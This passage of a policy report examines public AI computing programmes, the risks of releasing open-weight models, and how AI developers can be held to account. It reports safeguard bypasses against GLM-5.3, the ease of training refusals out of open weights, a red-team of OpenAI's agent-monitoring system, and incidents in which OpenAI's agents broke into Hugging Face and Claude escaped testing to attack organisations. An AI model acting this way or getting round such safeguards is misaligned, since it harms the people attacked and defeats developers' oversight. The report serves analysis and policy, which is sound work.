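Counting chips gives a similar result. A computer twenty times the size of Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. If each gigafactory chip were 2.3 times as powerful as an H100, like Google's TPUv7, all seven sites together would have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI had that month, two and a half years before the sites are due to open. Chips available in 2028 will probably be more powerful, but OpenAI's total will have grown too.

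The critics are right that public programmes on these budgets cannot match the hyperscalers. But hyperscalers build to serve hundreds of millions of customers as well as to train models, so a public programme could be useful at a small fraction of their size.

### What smaller machines can do

Most of the work that NSF highlights needs far less than frontier-scale computing. One team is training a model to recognise crop pests from 134 million images paired with text. Another is developing a model to help doctors plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. Researchers in Louisiana used NAIRR to show how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and a group at Cornell tested whether AI systems could untie simulated knots. These are selected successes, so they show what researchers can do with public chips but not what they typically achieve.

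By a rough estimate, the largest Innovator award would cover less than a third of the computing needed to train a model like the smaller Apertus, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so such a model needs 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 7.2 × 10²³. That is about 500,000 chip-hours if an H100 achieves 400 trillion operations a second in practice. The award would be enough to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens. Adapting an existing model takes far less computing.

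Public machines are also well suited to studying large models that others have trained. For example, NSF's National Deep Inference Fabric will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. This work requires enough memory to load the model, but not the chips needed to train it.

Running a public service may also be feasible. A health service with a million employees who used an assistant as often as the hospital staff in the earlier example would send 1.25 million requests an hour. If an eight-chip server can handle 9,000 requests an hour, it would need 139 servers, or about 1,100 chips. Offering the same assistant to a population of 60 million would take about 67,000 chips at the same rate of use, or two-thirds of the chips in a gigafactory.

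Olson argues that Britain's modest aim of "good enough" AI may be more realistic than France's attempt to create a rival to OpenAI. A bank that lost access to an American model could switch to a less capable British one for tasks such as summarising documents. The British model would be less useful for defending computer systems if attackers had a better one.

Training a model that matches the best commercial ones requires frontier-scale computing, as does studying abilities or dangers that appear only in the largest models. A country that wants to do this independently of American and Chinese companies would need much more computing power than any of the four programmes now provides, as well as the data and skilled staff to use it. Public bodies could also seek access to companies' models and chips for safety research, as the American government did when Anthropic promised it computing capacity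 in June.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

To find out whether a programme is too small, its managers would need to publish how many chip-hours applicants requested, received and used. They should also ask applicants how much they would request without a limit. If the machines were full and reviewers were rejecting good projects, more chips would help. If many hours went unused, the money might do more good if spent on engineers' salaries or help with preparing data.

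Researchers could use reviewers' scores to measure what access achieves. If a programme admits every project that scores at least 70 out of 100, they could compare teams that scored 70 to 72 with teams that scored 67 to 69. The two groups should be of similar quality, so later differences in papers, products and reusable models would mostly be due to access to the chips. Britain could do this for AIRR fairly cheaply. According to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, the evaluation contract was worth £265,224, about 0.1% of the programme's first £250 million.

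The argument about subsidies depends on other figures, above all the price public bodies pay per chip-hour, the market price at the time, and the share of each site that hyperscalers rent. Investors' plans would also show whether they would have built the site without public help. The figures won't exist for the gigafactories until they open, but the EU expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power, it can require them to commit to publishing the prices and the customers' shares.

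## Is it safe to release models that cannot be recalled?

Anyone with enough chips can keep running a published model, even if its developer later tries to withdraw it. This lets a hospital rely on the model, but it also means the developer can't stop a criminal from using it.

### What each side wants to avoid

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the controls that come with API access, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The model may still refuse harmful requests, as it was trained to, but anyone who has the weights can often train the refusals out. Nobody can recall the copies either. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 160 gigabytes and fits on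 an ordinary portable drive.

Supporters of open release worry more about companies controlling access to models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, guardrails kept the leading American models from helping with the investigation. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an older open model from Z.ai (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

A published model cannot be recalled, so a developer has good reason to wait when the possible harm is severe and poorly understood. It is less clear how long to wait, because the delay leaves smaller defenders without the tools and another developer may publish something equivalent.

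### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could have done anyway. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year with existing tools. A new open model would raise that to 130, but defenders use the same model to stop 20 of them. The marginal harm is 10 attacks, even if the criminals used the model in all 110. (These numbers are invented.)

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues built a method around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The researcher describes a specific threat, estimates the risk and the defences that exist without open models, shows what open models add, and asks how easily defenders could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most had skipped some of these steps. In most areas,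 the evidence was too thin to tell how much risk open models added. The evidence of added risk was clearer for sexual images of people made without their consent. The lack of evidence elsewhere did not show that the risk was small, and better studies were needed to measure it.

The answer also depends on the baseline. A developer that compares its new model with the open models already available will usually find that it adds little risk. But if ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, each one looks harmless, even though together they raise it by 63%. To detect the cumulative increase, regulators would have to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2024.

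The baseline for judging the risk of an open release should also include closed models, because a release adds less danger if criminals can already get what they want through an API. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks.

### What has changed since 2024

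The clearest change is that open models have become more capable. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, while Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the results apply more to poorly protected companies than to well-protected ones.

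Five months later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulations with stronger security, though neither model finished the hardest one. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes separate tests by the security firm Irregular. In those tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, more than any open model the firm had tested before.

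An unreliable model can still be dangerous if an attacker can easily try many times. A model that succeeds in one of ten attempts on average has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve independent attempts. The best closed model in the joint assessment succeeded in seven of ten. A company that notices the first failed attempt and fixes the vulnerability can remove most of the advantage of repeated attempts, but many small organisations would not notice.

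There is also better evidence on safeguards. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop working attacks on software. CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place, so its results are a lower bound on what a determined user could get. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the newer model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but CAISI also found gaps in the older model's safeguards.

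Less is known about biological risks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. CAISI measured how willing the models were to answer and how detailed their answers were, not whether the answers were correct, so the result is weak evidence about marginal risk.

The evidence of actual harm is much harder to interpret. Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, argued in the early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought attacks would have increased faster, but without a catastrophe. By then, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without any obvious disaster. A wave of critical security flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but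 admits he is nervous about it.

The calm and the October wave are both weak evidence. Defenders had used Mythos Preview for almost five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so the calm may be partly due to the restriction that Lambert considers unnecessary. The wave consisted largely of disclosures, and defenders with closed models also find and disclose flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a similar argument from sceptics, who note that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on several tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model with filters, so its launch is poor evidence of what would follow an open release.

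### How researchers measure the lag

On Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests into one score, the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch's researchers found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. They recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright, so the well-known four-month figure rests on a standard that is lenient towards open models.

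*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different general index and measures the lag more simply, as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because by this measure the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

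CAISI assumes that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). It estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. In its May report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

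CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on those questions.

*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, also reports a difference between public and private tests. For each test, the team measured the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 tests, the current lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Open models may do worse on private tests partly because outside hosting companies sometimes run them badly,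 but the team suspects that developers also train towards the public tests.

AISI tested each model's cyber skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on long simulated attacks. It then found a closed model with similar results and compared the release dates. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulations. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's cyber index, although GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 on one of the tests Z.ai published.

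| Source and date | What it tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including mathematics and software | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public and 8 private tests | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 months (private) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months |
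| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated cyberattacks | About 5 months |

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so it has shrunk there. The LessWrong post finds that the general lag has grown since R1. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI, but their measure is the time needed to match the first leading model of an era, and closed developers have usually moved on to better models by then. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

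### Why the true lag is larger

All these measurements depend on models that outsiders can test, and some models are never released. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in June, and an open model matches it in October. The public lag is four months, but the company was nine months ahead. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, Fable 5 came out 114 days later.

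Open developers also hold models back, but usually for less time. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November.

Outside defenders, such as a hospital's security staff, cannot use a model that a company keeps private. The company's lead gives them time to prepare only once the company gives them access or shares what the model has found.

### What defenders can do in four to seven months

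Suppose a developer restricts a dangerous closed model in month 0 and open models match it between month 4 and month 7. Before they do, trusted defenders must get access and find the flaws, software makers must write and test fixes, and users must install them. The durations in this table are invented, but the order of the steps is realistic.

| System | Finding the flaws | Writing the fix | Reaching users | Total | If open models match in month 4 | If they match in month 7 |
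|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 1 month | 2 weeks | Immediate | 1.5 months | Finished | Finished |
| Office software | 1.5 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 5 months | 1 month too late | Finished |
| Hospital equipment | 2 months | 2 months | 12 months | 16 months | 12 months too late | 9 months too late |

The lag is thus long enough for companies that update their own servers but far too short for equipment that needs new safety approval. Another three months would protect the office software but make little difference to the hospital. Disconnecting old hospital machines from the internet would help more, and a hospital can do that before anyone finds a specific flaw.

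The history of Mythos Preview follows this pattern fairly closely. Anthropic restricted it in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 around the end of August, a little under five months later. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in the meantime, but that figure counts flaws whether or not they were fixed. Organisations that Anthropic admitted in early June had less than three months before GLM-5.3 came out. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should not have to depend on a few closed companies for such tools. Z.ai also let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights, which was long enough for an emergency repair in a cloud service but for little else in the table.

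Competition among closed developers can shorten the window too. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 still had its provider's filters, so its release mattered less than an open release would have, but restricting one model achieves little if a rival sells an equally capable one to everyone.

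Publishing a fix can also create a new danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was while users who have not yet installed the fix remain exposed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on a web browser from published fixes before the update reached users. A rush of repairs during the window could therefore leave users who are slow to update worse off when the window closes. Software makers can reduce the danger by publishing the details of a fix only once users have it.

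Open models help defenders here as well, but not all equally. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face head Clem Delangue says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, since Delangue's technology company has staff who can use a new model the day it comes out.

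A lag helps only against threats that defenders can reduce before it ends. If a model gave ordinary people substantial help with a biological weapon, seven months might be enough to improve checks on orders for dangerous materials, but hardly enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. In that case a developer might do better never to publish the weights, or to leave the most dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving material out is less promising for cyber skills, because attackers and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge.

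### Distillation

How long the lag will last depends on why it is so short. One possible cause is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, and sometimes on the stronger model's reasoning. Companies commonly use distillation to make small versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

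American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in September 2026. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason for the narrow gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work. The company was founded in 2019 and released its first GLM model in 2021.

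The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at attacking software. Closed models often refuse to answer questions about attacks, so there would be fewer good answers to copy. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulations within months. According to Axios, Z.ai also improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, a method that does not require anyone else's answers. Distillation probably speeds up Chinese developers, but the public evidence does not show by how much.

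If distillation is the main cause, American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting customers who copy answers in bulk or by keeping their best models internal. If Chinese developers' own research is the main cause, those measures would burden honest customers and gain defenders little time.

### How the law treats open models

The European Union's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It exempts developers that publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence requires some commercial users to get separate permission,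 which would probably exclude Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 has a permissive MIT licence, so it could qualify.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft, even if they publish the weights. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's estimates for several leading open models of late 2025 and early 2026 are below that threshold, including 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, while its rough estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Newer open models may exceed the threshold. Amazon's Ergo, which uses 55 billion parameters at a time, would do so after about 30 trillion tokens of training, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The Commission can also designate a model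 below the threshold because of its abilities, which are a better guide to danger than the amount of computation when developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

For open models, the EU AI Act is most effective before publication. The Commission can order a model off the market, which works well if the model is offered through an API, but the order cannot remove copies of an open model from private machines.

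The American government's review process leaves out open models, though Axios reported in August that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. According to Semafor, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but suggested that developers of all powerful models should have to test them. An American rule could bind Amazon and Nvidia, and could restrict American companies that host or use models from Z.ai or Moonshot, but it could not stop those two developers from publishing models in China.

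The Republican chairs of two US House committees took that last approach in a report they released on 20 November 2026. According to The Record, they criticise American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, for adopting Chinese open models, and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. Their concerns are dependence on China and the security of the companies that use the models. Their recommendations would not stop criminals from downloading Chinese models. Nor do they object to open release itself, since they want American developers to release more open models.

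### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of open release should become more cautious if investigators of serious attacks repeatedly find that the attackers relied on an open model for help they could not have got from older tools or closed models. Few incident reports currently record which model an attacker used. Governments could ask for this information whenever a victim reports a major attack, which would let researchers settle much of the argument about marginal risk by counting the attacks that depended on open models.

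Controlled trials could supply similar evidence before any harm occurs. Researchers could give one group of volunteers an open model and another group only the tools available in 2024, then ask both to do a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. The groups would have to be large, because if 12 of 100 people succeeded with the model and 10 of 100 without it, the difference could easily be chance. If 40 succeeded with the model instead, the case for withholding it would be strong.

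The case for restriction would weaken if losses from cyberattacks stayed roughly level for a year after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, particularly among hospitals and small companies that never had access to Mythos. It would also weaken if someone developed safeguards that survive determined retraining by skilled outsiders. AISI says that no current method guarantees safety, but that combining several could reduce the risk.

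Both sides' positions should depend on how long open models take to match restricted ones. If that lag shrank to a month, restricting a model would allow almost no time for repairs, and governments would do better to work on the defences themselves. If it grew to two years, the same restriction would protect far more of the systems that are slow to update, which would strengthen the case for holding back the most dangerous models.

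## Who can be held to account under each model?

A developer that holds back a dangerous model also chooses who may use it, and the people it turns away may want to know why. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which one party has to explain its conduct to another, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. That other party is often a regulator or a minister, so the people affected may have no part in the exchange. Four tests together show whether they can hold anyone to account:

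- **Explanation:** someone has to explain the decision.
- **Checking:** someone else can compare the explanation with the evidence.
- **Challenge:** the people affected can contest the decision.
- **Consequence:** a penalty or a remedy can follow.

Passing one test achieves little without the others. For example, a company may explain in detail why it refused a customer, but the customer still has nowhere to take a complaint.

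### What companies publish

Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other developers have published safety frameworks, according to a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A framework describes which abilities the developer considers dangerous and what it would do if a model had them. The developer sets the thresholds for these abilities, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one, but outsiders can at least hold it to what it published.

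A California law passed in September 2025 made part of this a legal duty. The largest developers must publish a framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not punish whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic pays SpaceX about that much every 35 minutes to rent data centres, so the law probably relies more on embarrassment than on fines. New York adopted a similar law that December. President Trump signed an executive order the same month meant to curb state regulation of AI, as Chatham House notes, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

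The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford University, gives companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. IBM got 95 points, the highest score in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, according to Stanford University (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rounds the new average to 41 and puts it four points above the first edition's in 2023.

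The average score fell partly because the researchers made several of the index's indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney. If those four averaged 20 points, the other nine averaged about 49, and adding the four would account for half of the drop. The large differences between companies are more informative. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because the industry as a whole has little incentive to be open.

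Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* uses reports that seven companies wrote about themselves and reports that the researchers compiled for the other six, including Anthropic. The models the researchers scored, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now several generations old. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score 95 and still treat its customers unfairly.

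### When a company breaks a promise

Companies can be held to their published promises under American consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that falsely claims to test every model before release could face a case even where no AI law applies.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

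A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents it would not give to a transparency index, but the public learns little from them unless the FTC brings a case. A law against deception also encourages companies to be vague, since they can be penalized for breaking specific promises.

### Outside evaluation by invitation

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some details would help attackers and others are commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the details and share their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

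Such evaluators had already found problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI that automates AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. In another project, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

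METR's largest study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied data on training methods and computing power, test scores for internal models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Within that range, progress that used to take a year takes between four and about nine months.

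Most of the evidence that would help a reader choose between those figures is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

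These terms are much better than silence, but METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting the evidence, as well as its ability to summarise it.

Redactions on this scale can be avoided. In a pilot earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. Except where noted, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contains no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The pilot looked at whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, so it may have required fewer trade secrets.

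A company's public and private accounts can also differ in emphasis. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

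Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

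METR's unwelcome findings in May and November suggest that these ties have not silenced it. By August it had also raised commitments of about $71 million, which should help with staffing. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, and the supervisor can order the bank to change course. Mowshowitz, who praises Anthropic for allowing the study at all, suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

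### Two ways for a state to examine a model

Under the American order of June 2026, officials use a classified threshold to decide which models they want to see, and developers take part voluntarily. Lobbying reportedly cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House. Hurel, in a commentary for RUSI, accepts that governments may have good reasons to examine models before anyone else, but objects to criteria that no outsider can see. A developer cannot argue publicly that officials have misapplied a secret threshold, and voters cannot tell whether officials have left out a dangerous model.

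The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite approach and publishes the powers in advance. They form a sequence:

1. The Commission asks a developer for documents. *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
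3. The Commission can tell the developer to obey the rules or reduce a serious risk. *Article 93* also covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
4. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €1.2 billion for a company with sales of €40 billion, and €15 million for one with sales of €100 million.

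The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may ask for a model's weights, the machines that host it and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. METR got similar access only because Anthropic offered it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

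When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. This protects their independence, but it could count against evaluators who work inside the companies and know the systems best.

Developers also get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and their outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's file. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had asked in April for stronger rights of defence and better protection of model security. The Commission can make a developer turn off the logs that record what evaluators do, so that the developer cannot learn which tests they run and prepare its next model for them. But without those logs, the developer would find it harder to notice if the weights leaked through an evaluator's account.

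A company can avoid a formal finding by offering commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to settlements in European competition law. Such a settlement may fix a problem quickly, but the public may never learn whether the company broke the law.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reports that developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The procedural rules took effect eight days later, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

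The first case concerns the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a similar escape at Anthropic, where Claude attacked three organisations during tests. In October the European Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the agents had affected anyone in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called it the first test of the EU's AI rules.

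A spokesperson told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that failing to assess the risks of internal research could still count as a violation. If the companies' reading prevails, the EU will have compulsory powers over released models but little power over the internal ones that broke out. The American process can apply to a model earlier in its development, but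 only if the developer agrees.

### The tests applied to the five models

The table shows each model at its best. For utility rules, that requires a law obliging providers to serve customers and explain refusals, which neither the EU nor Britain has yet adopted for AI.

| Model | Explanation | Checking | Challenge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company control | What the company chooses to publish, plus what the law requires | Invited evaluators, and regulators with legal powers | No guaranteed appeal for refused customers | Fines for breaking safety or consumer law |
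| Utility rules | Published terms and a stated ground for each refusal | A regulator and its auditors | A complaint to the regulator | An order to serve, or a fine |
| Public provision | Published criteria and spending | Auditors, legislators and courts | Often limited to errors of procedure | New managers or ministers, but rarely chips for the applicant |
| Open release | What the developer publishes with the weights | Anyone with the skill and hardware | Nobody needs permission, but victims cannot stop a use | Action against the user, if anyone can find them |
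| User governance | Records that members can inspect | Monitors who answer to members | A vote or a hearing, for members | Fines or suspension, for members |

### Harm with no operator to answer for it

Open release makes AI easier to check than the other governance models do, but it can leave a victim with nobody to hold responsible. For example, someone could download an open AI model, train out its refusals and post the altered version online. A criminal could then run it on a private machine to attack a clinic.

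If someone commits a crime using a model that was openly published months earlier, they are guilty, but the police may never identify them. A company that hosts models for customers might have kept useful records, but the criminal did not need one to run the model. The original developer cannot withdraw the model.

The person who removed the refusals is probably not subject to the EU's duties for model developers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would be 1.4 × 10²⁴. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 10 million tokens of examples would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/600,000 of the threshold.

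A legislature could make the original developer pay for such attacks. The clinic would then have someone to sue, but small developers and universities might stop publishing models, and a foreign developer could ignore the judgment. Imposing duties on hosting companies instead would reduce openness less. These duties could cover most use of the largest models, since few people can afford the hardware to run them, but they would not help with small models that run on a laptop.

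### One refusal under all five models

Suppose a university team wants to look for security flaws in hospital infusion pumps. It needs 100,000 chip-hours and a model that will answer questions about attacks, but its request is refused.

Under company control, the developer might tell the team in a short email that it does not meet the requirements. The team can apply again, try a competitor or ask a well-connected colleague to intervene, which favours famous universities. The FTC could help only if the developer had misled applicants. The AI Act lets companies that build products on a model complain that its developer has broken the Act, but turning away a researcher doesn't break it. The developer could easily offer its own remedy by giving a written reason and letting someone outside the access team review the refusal.

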